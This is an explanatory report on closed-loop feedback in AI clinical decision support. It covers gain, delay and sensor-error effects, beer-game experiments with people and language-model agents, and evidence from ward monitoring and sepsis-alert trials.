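# Closed-loop feedback in AI decision support: when continuous monitoring improves safety and when it adds new ways to fail

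## What is a closed loop in AI decision support, and what are its stages?

Decision-support systems are programs that interpret data and recommend an action, leaving a person to decide. Many now work continuously. The software takes in measurements and makes a recommendation, somebody acts on it, and the next measurements include the effect of that action. Engineers call this a closed loop. It can reveal a wrong recommendation in time for somebody to correct it. But every added sensor, alert and response can also fail, and the loop can carry a mistake into later recommendations as easily as a correction.

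In a simple case, a computer on a hospital ward recalculates every patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts a team when a score reaches a threshold. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied such a system in use on four general medical units at Stanford Hospital. The score was the Epic Deterioration Index, made by the health-records company Epic Systems. It is a logistic regression, a statistical formula that weights its inputs and turns their sum into a risk. It uses 31 clinical measures from the patient's electronic record to estimate the risk that the patient will die in hospital, have a cardiopulmonary arrest, move to intensive care, or need a rapid response team (staff with critical-care skills who come to ward patients who are getting worse). Scores run from 0 to 100,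 and Stanford set the alert at 65. According to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, Epic has not made public how it structured and trained the formula.

At Stanford, the alert went to the patient's own nurse and physician. Elsewhere, a warning may go directly to the rapid response team, often based on much simpler criteria than a 31-input formula. *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care* lists the usual criteria, including a heart rate below 40 or above 130 beats per minute and an oxygen saturation below 90% in a patient already receiving oxygen.

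### One trip round the loop

Suppose a 76-year-old woman is in hospital with pneumonia. At 2 pm her nurse measures a faster breathing rate and a lower blood pressure than in the morning and enters both in the record. At the next recalculation, the computer combines them with her latest blood results, and her score rises from 52 to 67. This is above the threshold of 65, so the software alerts her nurse and her physician. They hold a short structured meeting and work through a checklist of possible causes. Stanford instructed staff to consider preventive steps but didn't require any particular one. Here, they give fluids, change the antibiotic and ask for more frequent observations. At 4 pm the nurse measures again and the score falls to 58, which completes one cycle of the loop. If the score had risen to 72 instead, the nurse and physician would have had reason to reconsider the treatment.

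The Stanford system recalculates its score every 15 minutes, but staff still have to take measurements such as blood pressure. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the protocol for a study of the system, specifies that the formula uses the most recent data available. On a ward where nurses take vital signs every four hours, sixteen scores in a row can therefore rest on the same pulse and blood pressure readings. The protocol also treats the model as only one of three parts, alongside the means of delivering its predictions to staff and the routine that staff follow afterwards, so most of the loop depends on people.

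### Open and closed loops

The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback* distinguishes closed-loop from open-loop control by whether the controller uses a measurement of the output it is supposed to control when choosing its action. *Introduction to Control Systems* gives an electric toaster as an example of open-loop control, since it runs for its set time whether or not the bread burns. A person steering a car with their eyes open is an example of closed-loop control.

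The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a control-engineering textbook, defines a closed loop as a cycle of systems that influence one another. If something breaks the cycle, the loop is open. A ward score that staff calculated once, at admission, and used only to choose a bed would be open-loop, however good the formula. Recalculating the score makes a closed loop possible but doesn't guarantee one. If nobody answers the ward's alerts, the loop is still open, even though the sensors and software run continuously.

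A closed-loop controller acts on the gap between the actual and the desired value, so it can hold a system steady even when conditions change in ways its designer did not foresee. FBSwiki also lists drawbacks: feedback can make a system unstable, it can carry sensor noise into the system's behaviour, and it makes the parts depend on one another. The outcome depends heavily on how strong the response is and how late it arrives.

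Some writers on industrial control use "closed loop" only for fully automatic systems, and in medicine the phrase often means a device that treats the patient by itself. The example of the driver at the wheel is a good reason to prefer the wider meaning, in which a person may carry out any of the steps.

### The stages, and four ways of dividing them

The events on the ward fall into five stages: sensing, interpretation, decision, action, and observation of the result. Several fields have described much the same cycle but divided it into stages differently.

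*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is a standard reference in research on people and machines. It separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. A designer can automate each one to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. It is therefore more useful to ask which functions of a ward score system are automated, and how far, than whether the score is automated. At Stanford, the analysis was fully automatic and the acquisition of information partly so, while staff chose and carried out the treatment by hand.

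John Boyd, a US Air Force strategist, described a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, often shortened to OODA. The diagram in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* shows orientation as making sense of observations using previous experience, cultural traditions and new information. Arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" lead from orientation straight to action and back to observation. A strict sequence of stages leaves out this direct path to action, which an experienced nurse takes when reaching for the oxygen mask before any meeting.

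*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes a closed loop for managing computer systems. It proposes that large systems should manage themselves because they were becoming too complex for human administrators. In this design, an "autonomic manager" monitors a managed element, such as a server or database, analyses what it finds, plans a change and executes it. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge.

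The newest of the four schemes, from *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), reduces the loop to sensing, decision-making and intervention. The paper counts a decision to do nothing as a pass through the loop. It also draws on an older result in cybernetics, that a good decision-maker needs a good model of whatever it is trying to influence.

| Stage | Parasuraman and colleagues | Boyd | Kephart and Chess | Chin and colleagues |
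|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Information acquisition | Observe | Monitor | Sensing |
| Interpretation | Information analysis | Orient | Analyse | Mostly within decision-making |
| Decision | Decision selection | Decide | Plan | Decision-making |
| Action | Action implementation | Act | Execute | Intervention |
| Observation of the result | No separate stage | Feedback to observation | Back to monitoring | Part of the next sensing |

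The rows match only roughly. In IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2004), for example, the monitoring step also organises raw details into situations that need analysis, which Parasuraman and colleagues would probably already count as analysis. These disagreements seem harmless as long as a writer makes clear which step went wrong.

The bottom row matters more. All four schemes leave observing the result to the next round of sensing, which is enough for a thermostat. The plan-do-check-act cycle has a separate step for checking. *The OODA Loop and Lean* describes that cycle as a way for a team to test and improve a process, whereas Boyd's loop represents how a living system deals with its surroundings. Decision support also needs a separate checking step, because judging a result takes more than a new measurement. A score built from physiological measures can reflect a rise in blood pressure. But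 to learn whether the alert helped, somebody also has to know that the patient received fluids and have some idea of what would have happened without them.

### Monitoring, decision support and automatic action

Kephart and Chess expected self-managing computers to arrive gradually. Automated functions would first collect information for human administrators, later suggest actions, and eventually make and carry out lower-level decisions themselves. People often call all three steps "AI monitoring", though they carry different risks. A screen that displays a heart rate is monitoring, software that recommends calling the physician is decision support, and a pump that changes its own dose is automatic action.

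Whether a system is a closed loop does not depend on how sophisticated its software is. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, point out that wearable sensors acquire data, whereas closed-loop devices deliver therapy and may contain no machine learning. A thermostat, for example, is a closed loop that uses no AI. An AI model can also work without a loop, as when it reads a single scan and never receives another.

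The most important feature of a system that can act is whether a person can intervene. Koen Cobbaert (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three arrangements. Under direct control, the AI performs a task and then waits for the user. Under supervisory control, it senses, decides and acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. Under no control, it also senses, decides and acts on its own, but nobody can intervene in time. One device may use all three for different functions.

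The Stanford system is a borderline case between monitoring and decision support. The software sent alerts without human approval, but the alerts recommended a conversation and did not specify a treatment.

### Three loops at three speeds

The ward example above describes the action loop, the fast cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and sensing again. Each cycle takes minutes to hours on a ward, where clinicians close the loop, but may take only seconds in an automatic device that closes the loop itself.

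It sits inside an oversight loop, in which a person or a second system watches the AI and can correct or stop it. A physician who dismisses an alert they judge mistaken is doing this for one patient. Stanford's operations team did something similar for the whole system when it generated silent test alerts that never reached clinicians. Oversight has to act before the harm occurs, and sometimes a person cannot react quickly enough. Cobbaert argues that direct human control of a machine-learning robot that operates on the eye could be less safe than letting the robot act, and that the best supervision combines continuous oversight with periodic review of results. The periodic review can protect later patients, though it comes too late to help the patient being operated on.

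The learning loop is slower still, usually taking months or years. Analysts, hospital managers or the software's maker use records of past cases to evaluate the model, adjust it or retrain it. Stanford did this once before launch, when it tested Epic's formula on 6,232 of its own patients and chose 65 as the threshold. The loop often stays open, because a hospital can measure a model's performance for years without changing anything. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* argues that monitoring results must be used to update the model, and quickly. The measure of speed is "data-action latency", the delay between collecting data and acting on it.

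Each cycle of the action loop produces records for the learning loop, which sets the threshold at which the action loop responds.

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, instead divide the loops by timescale. In the short-term loop, clinicians' trust rises or falls as they see the AI succeed or fail. The medium-term loop is organisational learning, which is close to the learning loop described here. The long-term loop is deskilling, in which clinicians who rely on the software lose the ability to check it. Karraz and Shahin offer these as propositions for others to test, but they are still a useful reminder that the people in the action and oversight loops change over time, whether or not anyone planned for it.

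### Two meanings of "negative feedback"

In engineering, the "negative" in negative feedback refers to subtraction. A controller subtracts the measured value from the desired one and acts to shrink the difference, as a thermostat does to keep a room at 20 degrees. Engineers mostly want this kind of feedback. Positive feedback enlarges the deviation, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

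In clinical prediction, "negative feedback loop" also describes how acting on a model's correct predictions can make them look wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the prediction then looks like an overestimate in the records. An engineer would say the feedback worked properly, but the case becomes a source of error for an analyst evaluating the model.

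Balcarcel and colleagues use "positive feedback loop" to mean a self-fulfilling prophecy. A model predicts that a group of patients is unlikely to survive, so doctors withhold a treatment, more of the group die, and retraining on those deaths lowers the next survival prediction further. The two uses of the term roughly agree here, because the error grows with each cycle.

Calling feedback "self-correcting" when it shrinks a deviation and "self-amplifying" when it enlarges one avoids the confusion. It also helps to say whether the deviation is the patient's or the model's.

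### Counting right and wrong alerts

Any loop that starts with an alert depends on how often the alert is right, and three measures describe this. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call "recall", is the share of real events that trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of non-events that do not trigger one. Positive predictive value, or "precision" in machine-learning papers, is the share of alerts that are correct.

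Gallo and colleagues report that precision and recall were both 20% at the Stanford threshold of 65. Converting these rates into numbers of patients also requires knowing how common deterioration is. In *Early detection of deteriorating patients in general wards*, 33 of 706 ward patients deteriorated, or about 5%. The figures come from different hospitals, so combining them is only an illustration, but for 1,000 patients it gives the following counts.

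| | Deteriorates | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| No alert | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 10 out of 50, or 20%, and positive predictive value is 10 out of 50 alerts, also 20%. The same system's specificity sounds excellent by comparison, at 910 out of 950, or about 96%.

Positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, the share *p* of patients who really deteriorate:

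positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

If the hospital used the same score on a healthier ward where only 1% of patients deteriorate, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, fewer than 5% of alerts would be correct. Figures per score can also be very different from figures per patient, because each patient receives 96 scores a day, so readers have to check which one a study reports.

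The "no alert" row matters as much as the alerts. Karraz and Shahin suggest that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as active reassurance, regardless of what they know about the system's misses. In the table, 40 of the 950 patients without an alert deteriorate anyway. The absence of an alert lowers a patient's estimated risk only from 5% to 4.2%, which gives a nurse little reason to skip a check.

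## When does feedback steady a system, and when does it make things worse?

An alert that is wrong four times in five can still be part of a useful loop, because staff can use the next measurements to correct their earlier response. Whether those corrections steady the patient or make things worse depends mainly on their size and timing. Control engineers have calculated the effects of size and timing in simple systems, and psychologists have studied how people try to manage more complicated ones.

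### What feedback can correct

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 10 units above target, and a dose of a drug meant to remove the excess works only half as well as expected. A single dose leaves the pressure 5 units too high. A clinician who measures again after each dose and sets the next one to remove what remains reduces the excess from 10 to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. This works even if the clinician doesn't know why the drug is weak or whether pain, fever or something else is raising the pressure, because each dose depends only on the remaining excess.

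Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, describe dealing with uncertainty as a very important use of feedback, since hardly any mathematical model describes a real system exactly. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, says feedback can also make good systems from bad components, as it does in amplifiers. The University of Notre Dame slides *Stability, Robustness and Performance* state that without uncertainty there is no need for feedback. For example, if every patient responded exactly as predicted, a clinician could write down the whole treatment at admission.

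### Gain and delay

The instability that feedback can cause has a great deal to do with delay. A one-line rule is enough to show the problem:

x(t + 1) = x(t) − K·x(t − d)

Here x is the deviation from the target, t counts the steps, K is the gain and d is the delay in steps. At every step, the controller subtracts a fraction K of the deviation from d steps earlier. The deviation dies away only if K lies between 0 and 2cos(dπ/(2d + 1)). The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.62 with two steps and about 0.15 with ten. If K is negative, every action pushes in the same direction as the deviation, so the feedback amplifies it from the start.

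The table gives some examples. In each column, the deviation has been 10 for a while, so the delayed measurements are also 10.

| Step | K = 0.8, no delay | K = 0.8, one-step delay | K = 0.8, two-step delay | K = 0.3, two-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6 | −6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −7.6 | −14 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −15.6 | −1.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −10.8 | −2.3 |
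| 6 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.4 | −2.6 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 12.9 | −2.3 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 21.5 | −1.6 |
| 9 | 0.0 | −3.8 | 21.2 | −0.8 |

With a gain of 0.8 and a two-step delay, the deviation falls from 10 to 2 after one step. But the next two corrections still respond to the original deviation of 10, so each subtracts another 8. The first upward correction arrives only after the deviation has reached −15.6. The deviation then rises past 20 before falling to −32. Each correction was right for the measurement it used, but because those measurements were two steps old, the corrections together amplified the deviation.

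When the gain K is at its limit, the swings neither grow nor shrink. Substituting a steady wave, x(t) = cos(θt), into the rule shows that the two sides match only if θ = π/(2d + 1) and K = 2sin(θ/2), which is the limit above in another form. A full cycle at the limit therefore takes 4d + 2 steps, or ten steps for a two-step delay. The delay alone is enough to produce this regular cycle, though an observer might look for an outside cause with the same rhythm.

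A smaller gain restores stability but slows the correction. With K = 0.3 and the two-step delay, the deviation overshoots only to −2.6 and then settles. To avoid any overshoot, K has to be 4/27 (about 0.15) or less, and the loop then needs nine steps to remove 90% of the deviation, compared with two steps when there is no delay and K = 0.8.

### Why faster checking may not help

When the response delay d is one step or more, the system is stable only if the gain multiplied by (d + ½) stays below about π/2, or 1.57. The extra half step arises because each measurement guides the treatment until the next one, so the information is on average half a checking interval older than the response delay alone would make it.

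Suppose staff check a patient every hour and correct 80% of the deviation they find, but each treatment takes two hours to work. Hourly checking adds half an hour to the delay, for a total of 2.5 hours, and 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0, which is above the limit. Continuous checking with the same hourly rate of correction removes only that half hour, and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 is still just above the limit. If the treatment worked in one hour, hourly checks would be enough, since 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

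More frequent checking can do harm. If staff check every half hour instead of every hour and still remove 80% of the deviation each time, they double the gain per hour but hardly change the delay. The safe way to use the extra measurements is to make smaller corrections or to wait for the last correction to take effect.

Frequent measurement is still useful because it shortens the wait before anyone notices a new problem and catches events that begin and end between widely spaced checks. On a ward where nurses take vital signs every four hours, the interval adds two hours to the average delay, so a continuous sensor could help a good deal. When a computer recalculates a score every 15 minutes, the interval adds only about 7 minutes, so recalculating every minute would help little.

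It therefore helps to know what causes a delay. Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, separate dead time (before the system starts to respond to a decision), time constants (how long the decision needs to take effect) and information delays (before the decision-maker learns of the effect). On a hospital ward, these might be the wait for the pharmacy to send an antibiotic, the hours the drug needs to work, and the wait for the next blood test. A new sensor shortens only the information delay. The three delays look alike to the person waiting for a result, and they can be long. Brehmer (1989), in *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems*, notes that the effects of some actions in industrial plants may not show for hours. Retraining an AI model on last year's records is also a correction, delayed by months.

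### Errors in the sensor

The standard control diagram, as in the lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, has separate inputs for disturbances to the system and for measurement errors. The difference matters because feedback has opposite effects on the two.

Take a disturbance first. If something pushes the deviation up by 4 units at every step, the rule above with no delay settles at a deviation of 4/K, which is 10 for a gain of 0.4 and 5 for a gain of 0.8. A stronger response holds the disturbance more tightly. Now suppose instead that the sensor reads b units too high. The rule becomes

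x(t + 1) = x(t) − K·[x(t − d) + b]

and the corrections stop only when the bracket is zero, at x = −b. The gain has dropped out. If a blood pressure monitor reads 10 units too high and a clinician treats to a target of 70, the true pressure settles at 60 while the screen shows 70.

A constant measurement error therefore becomes an equal error in the patient's actual pressure, and tuning the loop better only makes this happen sooner. If the body also pulls the pressure back towards its own level, the loop may pass on only part of the error. The fault doesn't show in the reading, because the loop has brought the reading exactly to the target. Without feedback, the same faulty monitor would have given the clinician a wrong reading but would not have changed the patient's pressure. Detecting the fault requires a second source of information, such as a clinician who looks at the patient, and an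 automatic device may not have one.

Chin and colleagues write that sensing can fail through distortion and bias, too little detail, lagging indicators or total sensor failure. Total failure is often the easiest to handle because people are unlikely to mistake a blank screen for normal readings.

A feedback loop can also turn random measurement errors into real swings in a patient who needed no treatment. If independent readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 units, a loop with a gain of 0.8 and no delay produces swings with a standard deviation of about 2.4. A gain of 0.2 reduces that to about 1, but the loop then takes about ten steps to remove 90% of a real deviation. Averaging the last five readings cuts the scatter by more than half, but it adds delay because those readings are two steps old on average.

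### Several sensors with one weakness

Engineers often install several sensors and go by the majority. If three sensors are each wrong 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, at least two are wrong at the same time about 0.03% of the time. Suppose instead that one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three at once, such as a fault in a shared power supply or a bug in shared software. The majority is then wrong about 0.12% of the time, four times as often. Adding more sensors of the same kind cannot bring the rate below 0.1%, which is the rate of the shared failures.

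Repeated ward scores are an extreme case of what engineers call common-cause failure. If a nurse mistypes the pulse and a computer calculates sixteen scores in a row from the same vital signs, all sixteen share the mistake, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

### People controlling delayed systems

The best-known experiment on delay uses the Beer Distribution Game, a board game MIT developed to teach management students. Sterman (1987) studied its players in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, the working paper behind a 1989 journal article. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much to order from the next firm up the chain, and deliveries take several weeks. Each week a player also pays 50 cents for every case of beer in stock and a dollar for every case owed to a customer. Players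 may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees customer demand, which is four cases a week until week 5 and eight from then on.

Sterman collected records from 48 games with 192 players and analysed the 11 games (44 players) that had no serious accounting errors. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Orders and stocks rose and fell with an average period of 21 weeks, although demand had changed only once. Customers had raised their orders by 4 cases, but at the peak the factories had raised theirs by 28. The discarded games tended to be slightly less stable, so these figures may understate the problem.

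To find out why, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line)

The supply line is the beer a player has ordered but not yet received. The gain is α, and β is the share of the supply line the player takes into account. On average, the rule explained 71% of the variation in orders. The average β was only 0.34, and just five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of their supply line. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. A clinician who gives a second dose of a painkiller before the first has had time to work makes the same mistake.

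In simulations, the best settings were α = 1 and β = 1, meaning that players could safely correct the whole gap every week as long as they counted everything on order. The earlier rule for x behaves similarly. If the controller with a gain of 0.8 and a two-step delay first subtracts the corrections already on their way, the deviation falls from 10 to 2, 0.4 and 0.08, as it did with no delay, but two steps later. Tracking pending corrections makes the delay much less harmful, but only if the controller can predict their effects fairly well, which is easier with beer orders than with antibiotics.

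The players mostly misread what had happened. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch customer demand, most drew a wave that peaked at between 12 and 40 cases and then fell. Few suggested that their own orders had caused the swings. Clinicians who overcorrect could likewise come to believe that their patient is unstable.

Better information helps only partly. Croson and Donohue ran versions of the game in which every player knew how customer demand varied and other common causes of the swings, such as having to order in batches, were absent. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reports that the swings remained, partly because players still undercounted the supply line. In a related experiment by the same researchers, described in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), letting players see everyone's stocks reduced the swings but did not remove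 them.

Brehmer's experiments used simulated forest fires, which spread while the fire-fighting units travelled. In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder gave ten students eight units each. A fire close to the base needed one unit, and a distant fire needed four because it would have grown by the time they arrived. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to close fires and 4.2 to distant ones. They also moved most of their units to better positions before any fire broke out.

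In a second experiment, 40 students had to keep their units where they were until a fire started. They learned to respond faster and with more units, increasing the number they sent in the first moments of a fire from 1.6 to 2.5, but they sent no more to distant fires than to close ones. They lost the base in 84 of 800 trials, compared with 2 of 280 in the first experiment, though this comparison is rough because the experiments also differed in pace. The best students sent more units than the others but were no better at telling the fires apart. Brehmer and Elg found much the same with 46 students, who still sent more units than necessary after 60 practice fires with feedback.

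Sending every unit at once is a sensible policy for a fire, because extra units cost money but don't make the fire worse. Responding with everything available is a poor policy for blood sugar, where too much insulin is as dangerous as too little. The students in these experiments could also watch their units move across the screen. Brehmer and Nählinder report that people in earlier studies had considerable trouble with dead time and delayed reports, possibly because they had to infer those delays. Staff on a hospital ward have to infer most delays too.

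People can get better at handling delayed feedback with practice. *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving* (Funke, 1995) describes an experiment in which participants controlled a simulated temperature for 1,200 cycles with no delay, a short delay or a long one. Longer delays made their control worse, and telling them about the delay in advance didn't help, but even those with the long delay eventually learned the task. Fu and Gonzalez likewise found that players of the beer game improved significantly when they played repeatedly. Participants in both studies could repeat the task under nearly the same conditions, which clinicians rarely get to do because patients and delays vary. The participants' results before they had practised are therefore probably the better guide to how clinicians would perform on a ward.

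### AI agents in the same game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of all four firms in the beer game and compared them with more than 100 students. The best model, Qwen-3 4B, cut costs by 77% compared with the student teams, and by up to 80% when given extra information and spending limits. These models were fairly small, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

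However, costs varied widely around these averages. Over 30 runs with identical demand, the standard deviation of total cost was 26% of the mean for Qwen-3 4B and 45% for GPT-5 mini. Small differences between runs grew from week to week and from the retailer up to the factory, as the delayed loop fed each odd decision into later ones.

Long and colleagues tried to reduce the variation between runs by drawing 10 or 100 answers from the model for every order and using the most common one. This did not make the runs more consistent. They argue that the model has no stable ordering policy and makes systematic errors, such as neglecting beer ordered but not yet delivered, so extra samples can repeat the same bad reasoning. Repeated samples from one model are therefore open to common-cause failure, as identical sensors are. A hard budget, which limited the gain by stopping an agent from placing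 huge orders after it ran out of stock, cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick.

Undercounting the supply line probably does not fully explain the swings in AI agents' orders. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), three types of agent all amplified demand up the chain, mainly because they let stocks run down and then reordered in large lots. Their stated reasoning suggested that they did track goods in transit. Long and colleagues also found that showing agents the goods on order brought little benefit and often made the swings worse, so models, like people, can evidently have this information and still use it badly.

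### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule for x assumes that a deviation stays constant until somebody acts, but a patient with sepsis gets worse in the meantime. If the deviation grows by 20% per step on its own, the gain K has to exceed 0.2 to counter that growth. With a two-step delay, K also has to stay below about 0.57. The range of workable gains narrows as the delay grows, and at five steps or more no value of K can hold the patient steady. Advice to respond gently is therefore incomplete. When a patient deteriorates fast, a gentle response also fails, and the delay itself has to be shortened.

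The rule also allows a deviation to swing to −15.6 and come back. A patient may not survive that swing, and many treatments work in only one direction. A nurse can give more fluid but can't easily remove it, just as Sterman's players could not send back beer.

The delay is fixed in the rule, but in the beer game it lengthens whenever a supplier runs out of stock. On a busy ward, a burst of alerts can likewise slow the response to each one. People's gain also changes as they learn, tire or lose confidence in the software, so no one can look up the value of K for a ward.

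Finally, the rule describes a single controller. If a nurse and a physician both respond to the same reading, each removing half of the deviation without knowing about the other, their combined gain is 1. With a two-step delay, a gain that high would not steady the patient, though either person's response alone would.

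## Do patients do better when AI or sensors watch them continuously and staff respond?

Theory can't predict how strongly or how quickly a real ward will respond, so researchers have to test monitoring on patients. The results are clearer for vital signs than for survival. In a randomised trial, continuous sensors shortened the time patients spent with low oxygen, and two large randomised trials of warning systems reported fewer deaths. But one of those two results depends on a statistical adjustment, the smaller trials are mostly inconclusive, and patients in some hospitals died more often when their doctors received alerts about kidney injury. Studies without randomisation mostly report benefits, often large ones, but several have weaknesses that could make monitoring look beneficial even if it had no effect.

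### Sensors and vital signs

Nurses who check patients every four hours often miss long periods of low oxygen. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which routine checks missed more than 90% of the episodes when a surgical patient's oxygen saturation stayed below 90% for an hour.

Khanna and colleagues tested whether continuous readings would help patients on two surgical wards in North Carolina. Every patient was given a wrist monitor that recorded oxygen saturation, heart rate, breathing rate and an estimate of blood pressure. For a year, one ward showed staff the readings while the other hid them, and the wards swapped about every four weeks.

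When the readings were visible, nurses got a phone alert if oxygen saturation fell below 90%, heart rate rose above 110 or mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mm Hg. Unanswered alerts went to other nurses on the floor and then to the unit manager. When the readings were hidden, only extreme values triggered an alert. Nurses took vital signs by hand every four hours either way, so the trial compared a four-hour feedback loop with a nearly continuous one, using the same sensors and wards.

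The analysis covered 798 patients whose age or medical history put them at higher risk of heart problems.

| Outcome | Readings visible (404 patients) | Readings hidden (394 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen, median minutes in 48 hours | 70.8 | 103.5 |
| Fast heart rate, median minutes in 48 hours | 66.0 | 72.6 |
| Low blood pressure, median minutes in 48 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Rapid response call | 33 | 44 |
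| Transfer to intensive care | 21 | 31 |
| Injury to the heart muscle | 60 | 65 |
| Death in hospital | 4 | 7 |

Only the difference in time with low oxygen is statistically clear. The medians are about half an hour apart, and after adjustment for differences between patients, the time was 14% shorter with alerts (95% confidence interval 5% to 22%). Blood pressure had little room to improve, since the typical patient spent no time below the threshold. Even with alerts, the typical patient still had low oxygen for more than an hour in every 48.

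It is hard to tell how the nurses achieved the improvement. Their notes on what they did at the bedside were too incomplete to analyse, and they started oxygen therapy in almost the same share of patients in both groups (55% and 54%). They may have given oxygen sooner, or sat patients up and asked them to breathe deeply. They may also have straightened finger sensors that had slipped, which would reduce low readings without changing patients' oxygen levels. The trial cannot separate these explanations because the same device triggered the alerts and measured the outcome. The statistical model also adjusted for death and transfer to intensive care, which is questionable because monitoring might affect both.

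Shorter spells of low oxygen should benefit patients, but the trial was far too small to show an effect on survival. With 11 deaths in total, one or two more in either group would have changed the comparison. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review by Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), gives 8,262 as the number of patients needed to detect a 20% relative reduction in deaths with continuous monitoring. The trials they could combine for this calculation had 927 patients in total.

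### Deaths in the randomised trials

Two trials of warning systems have included enough patients to provide some evidence about deaths. SCREEN tested an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the wards of five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. The alert was triggered when a patient showed two of three warning signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the patient's medical team, and both the nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it.

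At first, the software ran on every ward without showing its alerts. Groups of wards then began to see the alerts in random order, one group about every two months, until all wards could see them. This stepped-wedge design suits hospitals that want to introduce a system everywhere. However, patients with visible alerts mostly come from later in the trial than those without, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the alerts.

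The COVID-19 pandemic began during the SCREEN trial. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, reports that 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% in the silent group. The share who died in hospital within 90 days was almost the same, at 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) with alerts and 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) without. After adjustment for the wards and the time period, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Some adjustment was clearly necessary, but the benefit appears only after it, so the result depends on how well the statistical model accounted for an exceptional two years.

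A rough calculation suggests that the adjusted figure may overstate the benefit. The trial reported one death avoided for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths avoided in the visible-alert group. About 4,300 patients in that group triggered an alert. Of those, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of the patients whose alerts were silent, or roughly 330 additional patients. New antibiotics during the ward stay rose from 72.2% to 80.8%, or roughly 370 additional patients. To prevent that many deaths, the alerts would have had to save one life for every two or three patients who received extra treatment. Staff may have changed their care in ways these figures don't capture, such as giving the same antibiotics earlier, but the ratio is still surprisingly high.

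Staff responded weakly to the alerts. Nurses acknowledged the alert for 73% of the patients who triggered one, but only 14% of those patients had a lactate test (a blood test used to judge the severity of sepsis) within 12 hours.

SCREEN also found signs of harm. In the adjusted analysis, patients on wards with visible alerts had 24% higher odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest, 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment, and 30% higher odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, which infects the gut, often after antibiotics. They were less likely to need drugs to support their blood pressure or to acquire drug-resistant bacteria. The fall in deaths depends on the same adjustment, so if that result is reliable, the harms presumably are too.

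The other large trial, CONCERN, gives the strongest evidence that a warning score can reduce deaths. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to look in more often and write more notes. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the trial's protocol, describes software that uses these patterns to predict deterioration. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the score is updated hourly and makes the nurses' instincts visible to the whole care team. The rest of the team therefore learns of a nurse's concern sooner, which can help even if the software detects nothing the nurse has missed.

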